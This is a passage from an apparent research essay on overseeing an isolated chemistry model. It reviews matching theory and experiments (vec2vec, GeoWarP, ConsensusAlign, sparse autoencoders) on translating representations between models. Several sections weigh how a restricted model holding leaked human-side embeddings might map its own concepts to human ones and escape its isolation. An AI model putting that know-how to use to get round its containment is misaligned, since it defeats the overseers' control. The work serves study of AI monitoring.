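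Twelve hues spaced evenly around a colour circle have 24 symmetries. The distance between two hues depends only on how many steps apart they are, so turning the circle by any number of steps, with or without flipping it first, changes no distances. Of the 479,001,600 ways to match twelve hues with twelve hues, 24 therefore fit perfectly. An anchor that ties red to red leaves two, the correct matching and a flip about the line through red. The flip swaps orange with rose, yellow with magenta and so on, but leaves red and the opposite hue, cyan, in place. A second anchor at cyan would not rule out the flip, while one at any of the other ten hues would leave only the correct matching.

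*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) proves the general version of this. If σ is any symmetry of the first table, then L(π∘σ) = L(π) for every matching π, because applying σ first only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A better search algorithm cannot break the tie, and neither can more items that preserve the symmetry. The proof uses the symmetry of just one table, so a symmetric space is hard to match even if the other space is irregular.

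Mirror-image molecules may be a case that structure alone cannot match. Carvone has two mirror-image forms with the same energy; one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. A model trained only on atomic positions, forces and energies does not need to treat left-handed molecules differently from right-handed ones, so exchanging every molecule for its mirror image might leave the distances between the model's representations unchanged. If so, overseers could not tell from those distances which form was the spearmint one. One labelled sample might be enough to identify the handedness of every molecule, but each molecule might need its own label if the model did not record how the handedness of one relates to that of another.

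Xu and Kanan ran a matching algorithm with 5 to 320 random restarts to distinguish true ties between matchings from errors caused by too little searching. On an artificial ring of nine hues, the average distance between the right colour and the chosen one hardly changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points, the algorithm found the right matching at every number of restarts. Adding hues around the same circle, up to 72, did not remove the tie, but varying the colours' saturation and brightness did, even with only nine colours.

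It is harder to measure how close a collection is to having a symmetry. Xu and Kanan found that collections are ranked badly by the wrong matching that distorts their structure least. For example, a set of 93 colours contains near-duplicates, and swapping two almost identical shades causes very little distortion and very little harm. They instead looked for the least distorting relabelling that moves at least half the items by more than a quarter of the collection's diameter. On a standard geometry of colour, the distortion is zero for the nine hues and 0.33 for the 93 colours.

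They then used this measure to choose nine better colours, without looking at any trained network, and tested the choice on 93 representations from 12 vision models. For each representation, they split the units into two halves and tried to match the colours between the halves. The share of badly wrong matchings was 75 per cent with the original nine colours, 15 per cent with a random nine and 2 per cent with the chosen nine.

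Overseers could use the same trick, since they choose which molecules to feed into both models. A restricted model that obtained some human-side embeddings could use only the items those embeddings covered. Xu and Kanan suggest choosing inputs this way for comparing features between networks in general, but they have not tested it on language or natural images. They found no sign of a near-symmetry in 200 everyday objects, so exact ties may be mainly a problem for collections that someone deliberately made regular.

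### When the data fix the map

A map is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of data would determine it uniquely. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves that the map between two models' spaces is identifiable exactly when the data have no symmetry other than leaving every point in place. A symmetry here is a transformation that preserves both the distances between data points and how densely the data occupy each region.

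The theorem assumes that the data lie near a smooth, connected surface of limited extent, called a manifold, and cover all of it. Noise may move an observation off the surface, but the nearest point on the surface must still be the one it came from. Each model must give the surface smooth, reversible coordinates, so that different data points receive different vectors. Both models must represent the same source of data, but they need not have trained on the same examples.

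The two models also need a common notion of distance. The number of centimetres between two towns can vary with a map's projection, even though the road between them has a fixed length. Syrota and colleagues measure distances along the data surface, using each model's derivatives to convert its coordinates into that common measure. Straight-line distances between vectors generally differ between models unless their training happens to impose the same geometry. Some popular training methods also push vectors towards an even spread over a sphere, which is about as symmetric as a space can be.

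Syrota and colleagues then show that symmetry is easily broken. If data are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. Adding a small bump in density at one point leaves only the rotations about the axis through that point and the reflections in planes containing that axis. A second, smaller bump off the axis leaves one reflection, and a third bump, off the plane of that reflection, removes it. The bumps fix the map as anchors would, but they come from the data and need no labels. They prove that on any such surface an arbitrarily small change of density can remove every symmetry, and that a sufficiently small further change cannot bring one back. In this sense the map is *generically* unique.

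An arbitrarily small asymmetry is enough for the theorem but may be useless in practice. Syrota and colleagues aligned models of photographs of faces, where flipping every picture left to right nearly preserves the distribution. Their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts, and in each failure it matched most faces to their mirror images. Xu and Kanan found a similar problem with twelve striped patterns at evenly spaced angles: slightly jittering the angles did not improve the matching. So whether overseers can detect the asymmetry above the noise matters more than whether the symmetry is exact.

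Matching also depends on whether the two models have processed the same items. Syrota and colleagues prove that if they have, and the items are a random sample of at least three, the distances almost surely determine the matching, even when the underlying distribution is perfectly symmetric. This is because a random sample has irregularities that identify its items. Two independent samples don't share these irregularities, so the search has to rely on the shape of the whole distribution.

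Known pairs help in either case. On a surface of dimension d, d + 1 pairs are enough to fix a distance-preserving map if the points are close together and do not line up in a degenerate way. A circle has dimension 1, so it needs two pairs, as with the twelve hues.

These results help the overseer more than a restricted model with a few stolen embeddings. The overseer has both networks, so it can compute derivatives in each and use them to convert distances. Someone who has only a list of vectors can't do this without first building some model of where the vectors came from. A bigger obstacle is that the results require a common source of data. That is plausible for a chemistry model and a language model that process the same molecules, but not for a chemistry model and embeddings of everyday conversation.

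Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and training that has run to completion. Syrota and colleagues have results for finite samples, but they give no rate at which the error shrinks for independent samples. Their guarantees also cover only the best possible solution, which a practical search may miss.

### How much noise a matching can survive

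When points are scattered at random, the amount of noise that matching can tolerate depends on the number of points and dimensions. In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) take n random points in d dimensions, each coordinate with a spread of 1, and make a second copy with noise of size σ added to every coordinate. An observer sees the two distance tables without labels. When d is small compared with log n, the observer can match nearly all the points if σ is well below n^(−1/d), and every point if σ is well below n^(−2/d). No method can do substantially better, even one that sees the coordinates.

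In two dimensions, these scales are 0.1 and 0.01 for 100 points, and 0.01 and 0.0001 for 10,000 points. More points therefore require cleaner data, because each point has closer neighbours that the observer can mistake for it. Larger collections help reveal the overall shape of a space but make it harder to match every point exactly.

Points in many dimensions are much easier to tell apart. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (Wee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies n points in d dimensions, where d is far larger than log n. It writes the noise variance as σ² = d/(b log n), so a larger b means less noise. An observer can match nearly every point if b is above 2, but below 2 no method can match any fixed fraction of them as n grows. By this formula, the boundary for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions is a noise variance of about 5.4, more than five times the variance of the points.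 The observer in this model sees both sets of coordinates with no rotation between them, so someone with only distance tables can do no better.

If real representations behaved like this, a slightly noisier match would produce no translation at all rather than a rougher one. That is probably too pessimistic for broad topics, because Wee and colleagues assume points with no clusters. A model's vectors for metals may stay close together even when nobody can tell one metal from another.

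A third copy of the points lowers the boundary from 2 to 1.5. Between those values, two copies are useless for matching, but three allow nearly complete recovery. A proposed match between the first and second copies must also agree with the third, which eliminates many false matches. Overseers can get extra copies by giving the same molecules to several reference models. But the theorem assumes that the noise is independent across copies. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share some errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

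### Translation without a dictionary

The theorems so far assume that the two spaces cover the same items, or at least the same source of data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They ask whether anyone could translate sperm whale calls into English without examples of correct translations, even though whales and people communicate about different things.

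In their first model, each language expresses facts as links between things, such as which animal eats which. The target language has n things, with d links each on average, and the source language has r things. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the two languages' facts agree. After m sentences in the source language, with high probability, the error of the best-fitting translator is at most of the order of

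log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Only the second term shrinks as sentences accumulate. The first reflects ambiguities that would remain after any number of sentences, such as two groups of three animals with the same feeding relations. More links per thing reduce these ambiguities. Halving the agreement α quadruples the first term, so it would take four times as many links per thing to compensate.

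Their second model assumes nothing about the structure of the source language. The two languages share only a set of things that nobody would express in either, such as having died three times tomorrow. A translator that keeps producing such nonsense must be wrong. If T is the set of source texts, α is now the share of possible texts that count as nonsense, and Θ is the set of candidate translators, the error is at most of the order of

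log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of translators no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In both models the error falls as the language becomes more complex and as the common ground grows. The bounds do not account for computing time, and the authors describe both models as simplifications that do not capture natural language accurately.

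For the chemistry model, this is encouraging when the subject is compounds, because they have many relations that people have also written about. On subjects such as friendship, α may be close to zero, which would make both bounds too large to be informative.

The translator also starts out knowing a lot about the target language. Goldwasser and colleagues assume access to a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible sentence in that language, and suggest building one from a language model trained on human text. An overseer already has such a model, but an isolated model does not.

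### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the world beyond their perceptions but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave them knowing almost nothing, because any collection of things can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things.

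He illustrates structure with a diagram of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The dots and lines have the same structure as the people and their acquaintances. But one could take the same number of kitchen utensils and define a relation that holds between exactly the right pairs by listing them. Saying that *some* relation gives the utensils this structure therefore tells us only how many there are. Likewise, distances of 2, 3 and 3 could describe three molecules, three towns or three emotions if we can define "distance" however we like.

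The natural reply is to restrict which relations count. Newman considered counting only "real" or "important" relations, but found that this failed because nobody could judge a relation's importance while knowing only which things it connects. He concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that people know directly, roughly closeness in space and time. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends Russell by arguing that he already allowed people to perceive some relations. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that one later attempt to avoid the objection needs such a restriction after all, which suggests that some notion of natural properties may be indispensable.

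*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of purely structural knowledge. On the first, someone with such knowledge knows only how many things there are. On the second, they know how the things are related, which can be a great deal, but not which things they are. The second reading fits an isolated chemistry model fairly well. The model's distances contain rich information about how compounds relate, but nothing that connects a compound to its English name.

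Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) apply the debate to neural networks in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared language models' word vectors with brain scans of people reading or hearing the same words. They reply to Newman that shared structure is far from trivial once the relations are properly restricted. They measured the geometry of the two spaces by fixed methods, so the comparison could have failed. After they fitted a map between the two spaces using about 950 known pairs, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates up to a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance.

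Even a good structural match does not determine what an internal state is about, as Landau and Keren argued. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another that better explains the model's behaviour. For Williams, one must also show that the model uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

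### Holding one space or both

Newman's objection is strongest when only one structure is given and one can freely choose the relation on the other side. The matching theorems avoid it because they start from two structures, each measured before anyone looks for a match. The objective L(π) compares D¹ with D², so without D² there is nothing to minimise, regardless of the algorithm or computing power.

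Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which, alongside four English ones. The word *siarc* occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and only "sharks" occurs twice in an English one, so *siarc* probably means shark. From there a reader can work out the words for salmon and herring. Without the English sentences, a reader who knew neither language could still notice that one word occurs in every sentence and that *siarc* occurs twice in one of them. These facts about the structure of the Welsh would become useful once some English was available, but the reader could not tell from them that *siarc* is an animal.

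A restricted model cannot learn what its representations stand for from their lack of symmetry alone. In a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 3.5, each corner can be identified by its distances to the other two, but nothing in the triangle indicates whether the corners stand for solvents or feelings. If the model's space were perfectly asymmetric, overseers could match it easily because they can supply the other table, but the asymmetry would not give the model any human concepts. Either party could look for the map if it held both tables, so the overseers' only advantage at this stage is that they have both.

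The theorems do not rule out every way around this. A sufficiently capable model might infer what the concepts of evolved, social animals are probably like and use the result as a rough second table. It could then try to match the two tables, though the second might be inaccurate. How far this would get the model depends on its data and abilities, which matching theory does not cover.

Premise 2 also needs a qualification. Saying which human concept an internal state corresponds to requires a map, but benefiting from the state may not. Williams describes cells in a rat's brain whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings. According to several models of navigation, the rat uses this correspondence to find short routes without ever comparing its cells with a map drawn by somebody else. It can do this because it moves around in those surroundings. A restricted model that received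 regular feedback from people could similarly come to use a state that tracked their approval without ever matching it to the human concept of approval. Isolation therefore has to keep out this kind of feedback as well as human text and embeddings.

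## Matching experiments without pairs, with a few pairs and with many models

Under premise 3, the overseer has reference models and paired data as well as access to the restricted model. Researchers have measured how much these resources help by matching two spaces without any pairs, then adding a few pairs or more models. The results only partly favour the overseer. Pairs and extra models can make matching work where it would otherwise fail, but in some domains anyone who has both spaces can match them fairly well without any pairs.

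### Word translation without a dictionary

The oldest experiments of this kind used word embeddings, which a program learns for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, found that these embeddings form similar shapes in different languages. They fitted a linear map using the entries of a small dictionary as anchors, and the map also translated words that were not in the dictionary.

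In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) fitted the map without a dictionary. They trained it against a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to distinguish translated vectors from real vectors of the target language. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the two sets of vectors roughly overlap. The closest words across the two languages then form a provisional dictionary for refitting the map. For some pairs of languages, this worked as well as methods that used real dictionaries.

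Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, showed that the result depended heavily on favourable conditions. Between English and Finnish or Estonian, whose words take many different endings, the method found almost no correct translations. It also did badly when the two sets of texts came from different domains, or when different algorithms had produced the two sets of vectors. Simply treating words spelled the same in both languages as dictionary entries made the method much more robust.

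This should concern overseers, because a restricted model and a reference model differ in both their data and their design. It also suggests an easy way to get anchors. Written mathematics shares digits and operators with ordinary text, so overseers of a restricted model trained on it could use these symbols as identical words. The chemistry model in the running example reads no such symbols, so its overseers would have to get their anchors from databases.

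### How vec2vec translates between text models

Jha and colleagues extended the idea from single words to whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, learns to map vectors from each model's space into a shared space and out again. An input adapter A₁ converts a vector from the first model, a common network T processes it, and an output adapter B₂ turns the result into a vector for the second model. This translator is F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁, and F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ translates in the opposite direction.

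Since there are no correct answers to learn from, the training relies on four indirect requirements:

1. Discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, or to tell which model a vector in the shared space came from.
2. A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
3. A vector that goes to the other model and back should also return to where it started, so F₂(F₁(x)) should be close to x. This is *cycle consistency*.
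4. Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors, and so the distances between them.

Suppose the passages fall into two equally large groups, one about cookery and one about football. A translator that swapped the groups could still fool a discriminator, because the translated cloud as a whole would look right. If the reverse translator swapped them back, the cycle would be consistent too. The swap would violate the fourth requirement only if the groups differed in shape or in their distances to other passages, as we would expect from the identifiability theorems. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues removed the discriminators in the shared space, the cycle requirement and the inner-product requirement one at a time, and each removal reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00.

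Each vec2vec translator was trained on a million short passages per model, with no passage in both sets. A translated vector counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Across the 20 directions of translation among five text models, accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. In six of these, both models were built from the same type of base network, and untranslated vectors scored about as well. The other fourteen are better evidence, because untranslated vectors scored 0.00 and vec2vec scored at least 0.82.

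The training passages came from Wikipedia, and accuracy on other text depended on its subject matter. The fourteen harder translations scored between 0.53 and 1.00 on tweets but between 0.01 and 0.60 on medical records, where half scored 0.12 or less. Still, the translated vectors often revealed something about a patient's illness, even for diseases that the training passages never mentioned.

Jha and colleagues also translated to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures together with their captions. Although the inputs were still text, accuracy ranged from 0.00 (from CLIP to a model called GTE) to 0.72 (from CLIP to one called Granite). A successful match with one reference model is therefore weak evidence that a match with another will work.

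The number of vectors also matters. For one pair of models, the team used fewer vectors from the source model while keeping a million from the target model.

| Source vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 |

With 10,000 vectors, the translator ranked the right passage about 1,460th out of 8,192 on average, which is better than chance but would be of little practical use. A restricted model that obtained some human-side embeddings would probably be in this position, with plenty of its own vectors but few from the human side.

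The method also needs a second encoder and some knowledge of the hidden material, which an overseer has and an isolated model lacks.

### Matching pictures with text

Matching pictures with text is a harder test because vision and language models never receive the same inputs. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) makes the problem smaller by matching whole classes. For ten kinds of object, one can average the picture vectors within each class, take a text vector for each class name, and look for the one-to-one matching between the two sets that best preserves the distances within each set. There are 3,628,800 possible matchings, a manageable number. But somebody has to sort the pictures into classes first, and the pictures and text must cover the same classes.

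Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, removed the need for classes. Their method, GeoWarP, begins with a rough match and refines it:

1. Draw 10,000 vectors at random from each space and group each set into 30 clusters.
2. Match the 30 cluster centres in one space with the 30 in the other, so that the similarities among the centres agree as well as possible. Repeat this with 30 fresh samples and average the results.
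3. Use the average to pair individual pictures with individual texts, provisionally.
4. Find the rotation that best carries the pictures onto their provisional partners, then pair them again using that rotation. Repeat 100 times.

The clusters matter because different kinds of model agree mainly about broad groupings, as Koepke and colleagues found. When Schnaus and colleagues compared ways of starting the search on photographs and captions, starting from individual items worked much worse than starting from clusters.

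The study's main measure is an error score, the fraction of candidates that lie closer to a translated item than its true match does. A perfect map scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. The team tested seven vision models and three language models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, using one half of the collection for the vision models and the other half for the language models. The average error was 0.154, which means that about 6,200 of the 40,504 test captions ranked ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, has an error of 0.0006, which means that about 24 wrong captions ranked ahead.

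Even with an error of 0.154, the maps can tell broad categories apart. When the team used them to sort small pictures into ten classes by comparing the pictures with class names, the average accuracy was 47.4 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. For the combination of models used in the earlier class-matching work, accuracy rose from 37.3 to 69.1 per cent. GeoWarP also worked when the photographs came from MS COCO and the captions from a separate collection, so it does not depend on a hidden one-to-one correspondence between them, although the average error increased to 0.236.

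The researchers also connected the map to an image generator trained only on pictures. They translated captions into the picture space, generated an image from each, and had another program answer questions about its content. With no pairs, about 59 per cent of the answers agreed with the caption. One pair raised this to 62 per cent, ten to 67 and a hundred to 69, while real photographs scored 87. The images generated without pairs usually showed the right kind of scene but often lacked finer details. An overseer with a map of this quality could probably tell a representation's general subject, but could not rely on the map for anything more specific.

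### Scientific and medical data

Schnaus and colleagues also tried GeoWarP on fourteen pairs of spaces, most of them from the sciences. Eight of the results show the range.

| What the two spaces represent | Error |
|---|---|
| Crystal structures, in two sizes of the same atomic model | 0.001 |
| Brain scans of two people looking at pictures | 0.033 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in the same blood cells | 0.089 |
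| Gene activity in human cells and in mouse cells | 0.338 |
| Images of tissue and gene activity in that tissue | 0.369 |
| Mass spectra and the molecules that produced them | 0.475 |
| Magnetic recordings of brain activity and the words involved | 0.498 |
| Images of galaxies and their light spectra | 0.574 |

The first result is encouraging for overseers who want to compare chemistry models, although two sizes of the same model are about the easiest case. GeoWarP did little better than guessing when matching mass spectra with molecules, even though both concern the same compounds, so a shared subject isn't enough for a match. The brain recordings also gave no usable match with words, but that test had only 149 words and can't rule out a weak relationship.

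Across the fourteen pairs, the error was lower where the spaces had similar geometry. CKA, the global similarity score, accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in error, and it was at most 0.25 for all six pairs with near-chance error. But a high CKA did not guarantee a low error. One pair of measurements on the same cells had a CKA of 0.96, yet its error averaged 0.225 and varied a lot between runs.

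CKA is the score that best predicts whether unpaired alignment will work, but only somebody who already has matched pairs can compute it. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet judge reliably from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

### What a few pairs add

Several recent methods start from a small number of pairs and use the shape of each model's space to make up for the missing ones. STRUCTURE, which Gröger, Wen and colleagues introduced in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025), learns a shared space from the pairs and discourages changes to each model's original geometry. SOTAlign, by Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), also learns from unpaired items. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points while keeping the total distance between matched points as small as possible.

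GeoWarP can also use pairs to help match the cluster centres and to help estimate the rotation at every later step. Schnaus and colleagues gave GeoWarP, STRUCTURE, SOTAlign and five other methods the same pairs of photographs and captions, up to 1,000 of them.

With 20 pairs or fewer, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competitor's. With 100 pairs it was about three times lower, and with 1,000 a simple rotation fitted to the pairs did almost as well. Most other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none. On the ten-class sorting task, GeoWarP reached 79.6 per cent without pairs. Only STRUCTURE and the simple rotation also reached that level, and they needed 500 pairs.

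This comparison probably understates the value of pairs, because it used only one vision model and one language model, which are very easy to match. Their error without pairs is about 0.02, compared with an average of 0.154 for all 21 combinations. Pairs help much more when the models are hard to match. For the vision model iBOT-B and the text model MPNet, 1,000 anchors reduce the error from 0.447, which is close to guessing, to 0.0227.

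An overseer of the chemistry model could easily collect 1,000 anchors from chemical databases. Most of those anchors would add little to the map if the two spaces were easy to match, but if the spaces were hard to match, the overseer might not get a usable map without them.

### Pooling many models

Overseers can also use several reference models at once. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could replace pairs in *From Pairwise to Collective*. A researcher can run seven vision models on the same photographs, or three text models on the same captions, without knowing which caption belongs to which photograph. The researcher then knows which vectors from the vision models represent the same photograph, and which vectors from the text models represent the same caption.

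Their method, ConsensusAlign, joins each photograph's seven vectors end to end and compresses the result to 768 numbers. It does the same with the three vectors for each caption. It then uses GeoWarP's matching procedure once to find a rotation between the two pooled spaces. It also fits a map between each model and its own pool, which is easy because we already know which vectors match. Chaining these maps together translates from any vision model to any text model.

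Yin and colleagues ran all 21 combinations of models from five random starting points each, giving 105 cases, and counted an error above 0.05 as a failure. Fitting each combination separately failed in 68 cases, while the pooled fits failed in none. Pooling cut the average error from 0.1457 to 0.0099, which leaves about 400 wrong captions ahead of the right one instead of 5,900. A rotation fitted on all 41,391 true pairs has an error of 0.0036. On the difficult combination of iBOT-B and MPNet, pooling without any pairs gave an error of 0.0198, slightly better than the 0.0227 from 1,000 anchors without pooling.

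Pooling works partly because it makes the two sides more alike. The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, while individual combinations ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. The peculiarities of single models presumably partly average out, leaving more of what the models share. Anchors still helped a little. Ten reduced the average error of the pooled fits to 0.0058, and a thousand reduced it to 0.0045.

The same approach worked for English and Chinese, with five text models for each language and sentences from different halves of a collection of talks. The correct translation ranked first among 3,000 candidates 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for a map fitted on true translations and an average of 35.7 per cent for separate unpaired fits.

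The choice of models matters, however. Several of the original ten were closely related, and two were different ways of reading the same network. When Yin and colleagues allowed only one model from each family, the pooled fits beat the separate ones in 75 of 80 runs, but about a quarter of the individual cases failed. These collections were also smaller, so the failures may not be due only to the lack of related models. Adding more models could also do harm. A larger collection that included some unusual vision models failed in 84 of 105 cases, until the team gave less weight to models that were inconsistent with the rest.

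An overseer normally has many reference models but only one restricted model. It could naturally pool ordinary chemistry models as the references, then attach the restricted model using molecules that all of them can process. Yin and colleagues did something similar with vision models that were not in the original fit. Once attached, a small relative of two existing members had an error of 0.0093, compared with 0.1808 for one way of reading MAE, a model whose representations agreed poorly with the others. Judging by the MACE-OFF models described earlier, a restricted model with very narrow training data might attach just as badly.

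### Molecules and their descriptions

Yin and colleagues also ran a test close to the running example. They used five models that read molecules as SMILES strings and had never trained on ordinary text, and four text models that read written descriptions of compounds. The molecule models received 50,000 molecules, and the text models received descriptions of 50,000 different ones.

Alignment without pairs did no better than guessing, with an average error of 0.510 for separate fits and 0.524 for pooled ones. A rotation fitted on 26,407 true pairs reduced the error to 0.056. Even this map was fairly coarse. Out of 3,300 test descriptions, it ranked about 185 wrong ones above the right one on average, and it ranked the right one first only 6.2 per cent of the time. Matching X-rays and other medical scans with sentences from their reports followed the same pattern, with an error of about 0.5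 without pairs and 0.15 with them.

More computing power would not have solved this, because a wrong matching fitted better than the right one, as in the example of the mismeasured triangle. The search maximizes the similarity between matched vectors by adjusting the rotation and the matching. For molecules, the useless maps from separate fits reached an average similarity of 0.52, while the maps from true pairs reached only 0.27. When the researchers started the search from the maps from true pairs, five steps raised the similarity to 0.47 but also raised the error from 0.056 to 0.188.

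This is some of the best experimental support for including paired data in premise 3. On the chemistry model's own subject, pairs made a large difference, while extra models made none. It also suggests that a restricted model with stolen text embeddings but no anchors would fail to find a match by these methods, even for molecules. A better search criterion might change that, because the shared structure exists. A rotation fitted on true pairs between the pooled spaces had an error of only 0.020.

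These results need not conflict with the agreement that Edamadaka and colleagues found, because their language models read molecules in chemical notation. The text models here read what people had written about the compounds, which may mention where a substance occurs or what it does. Overseers who match the chemistry model with a language model's representation of chemical notation may still know little about how the chemistry model relates to what people say about a compound.

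### Knowing whether a map is right

Unpaired alignment always produces a map, even if it is worthless, and the molecule experiment shows that the search can give a worthless map a better score than a good one. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several vec2vec training runs because the method is unstable. When Schnaus and colleagues reran it on text models and averaged over the runs, half of the ten translations were at or near chance. GeoWarP was almost perfect on the same ten, so pairs were unnecessary there, but someone using vec2vec without pairs would have struggled to tell a good run from a bad one.

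A few known pairs are enough for a strong test of a translator. Suppose an overseer holds back 20 pairs and uses the translator to find each match among 8,192 candidates. Random guessing would have about one chance in 400 of getting even one right, while a translator with 80 per cent accuracy should get about 16. Twenty pairs might hardly improve a translator that already works, but they would show clearly that it works. The pairs should include some unusual items.

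Yin and colleagues tried to check maps without pairs by testing whether maps between other models produced the same matches. Given one failed map and one successful map for photographs and captions, this test identified the failed one 97 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the search's own score. The test's accuracy fell to 80 per cent when the team excluded models from the same families as those under test. For molecules, the test gave equally low scores to useless maps and to good maps made from true pairs, because all the maps it used for comparison had failed.

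Such a check also requires several models on each side. An overseer has several, at least on the human side, but an isolated model has only itself.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Does the overseer have it? | Does an isolated model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word translation with identical spellings | Vectors from both vocabularies, and some symbols in common | Yes, if the restricted model reads symbols that people also use | No second vocabulary |
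| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors from one space, and an encoder for similar material in the other | Yes, within the restricted model's subject | No second encoder |
| Blind matching of classes | Averages for the same classes in both spaces | Yes, for classes of compound | Its own side at most |
| GeoWarP without pairs | Unlabelled vectors from two spaces with similar geometry | Yes, though the geometry may differ too much | Its own side at most |
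| GeoWarP with pairs, STRUCTURE, SOTAlign | Vectors from both spaces, and from one to about a thousand pairs | Yes, from chemical databases | No second space and no pairs |
| ConsensusAlign | Several models on each side that process the same items | Yes on the human side; on the other side, only if comparable models exist | No |

The isolated model lacks a second space in every row, but only one row requires pairs. Premise 4 therefore depends much more on keeping human-side embeddings from the model than on keeping anchors from it. If a large set of text embeddings leaked to the model, it might be able to make some use of them without a single known match. The computing is modest. Yin and colleagues completed a pooled fit from stored vectors in 36 minutes on one 20-core processor. But the model would also need a way to record its own internal vectors and run the procedure on them, which networks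 do not ordinarily have.

It is hard to say how large a leak would be dangerous. vec2vec achieved almost nothing with 10,000 vectors from one side. Pooled fits on photographs failed with roughly 4,000 and 7,000 items per side and succeeded with about 10,000. But GeoWarP matched the two kinds of measurement on blood cells fairly well with about 1,200 cells per side, so no fixed number is safe for every subject.

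The subject of the leaked embeddings matters at least as much as their number. In the successful tests, both sides covered similar subjects, such as everyday scenes and captions of such scenes. Leaking embeddings of laboratory safety reports to a chemistry model would therefore be more serious than leaking embeddings of private conversations, because the safety report embeddings would connect compounds the model already represents with what people fear, overlook and check.

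## What overseers gain from reading and changing the model's internals

A map between two whole spaces can be coarse even when overseers have thousands of pairs, as the experiment with molecules and their descriptions showed. White-box access lets overseers study a single pattern of activity inside the restricted model. They can find what triggers the pattern, name it, and then change it to see whether the model behaves as the name suggests. They don't need a second model with a similar space for this.

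### How overseers name a feature

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network tracks internally. Suppose the overseers of the chemistry model want to know whether it tracks nitro groups, the clusters of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms found in many explosives. They would check roughly as follows.

1. Run several thousand molecules through the model, some with nitro groups and some without, and record the activity at one layer as a vector h for each molecule.
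2. Look for a part of h that rises and falls with the presence of a nitro group.
3. Check the match on molecules they held back.
4. Change that part of h while the model is running, and see whether the outputs change as expected.

Overseers can do step 2 with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from h. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The overseers adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for molecules with a nitro group and close to 0 for the rest. The vector w then gives the direction in which the model's activity differs between the two groups.

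A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each vector as

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

where fᵢ(h) is the strength of feature i and b is now a fixed vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features small, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one molecule. The result is thousands of numbered features without names. To name them, the overseers compare each feature's activity with the labels in a database.

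The usual score for this comparison is F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases in which the feature is active). Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out molecules contain a nitro group, and a feature is active on 45 molecules, 40 of which contain one. Its precision P is 40/45, its recall R is 40/50, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R) is about 0.84.

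For step 4, the overseers replace the feature's strength with a value they choose and run the rest of the network. If the feature stands for nitro groups, setting it to zero should make the model's energy predictions worse for nitro compounds and leave most others unchanged. A direction found by a probe can pass step 3 and fail this test, because a network may carry information that it never uses.

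The labels are paired data, since each one links a structure the model can process to a word people use. Even if an isolated model could run an autoencoder on its own activity, it would get a numbered list of features without names.

### Results from proteins and genomes

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) carried out all four steps on ESM-2, a model that learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. ESM-2 is a reasonable stand-in for a restricted model because it learns from amino acid sequences, not from anything people have written about them. Simon and Zou used a small six-layer version, in which each layer represents an amino acid as 320 numbers, and trained autoencoders with 10,240 features per layer on five million proteins.

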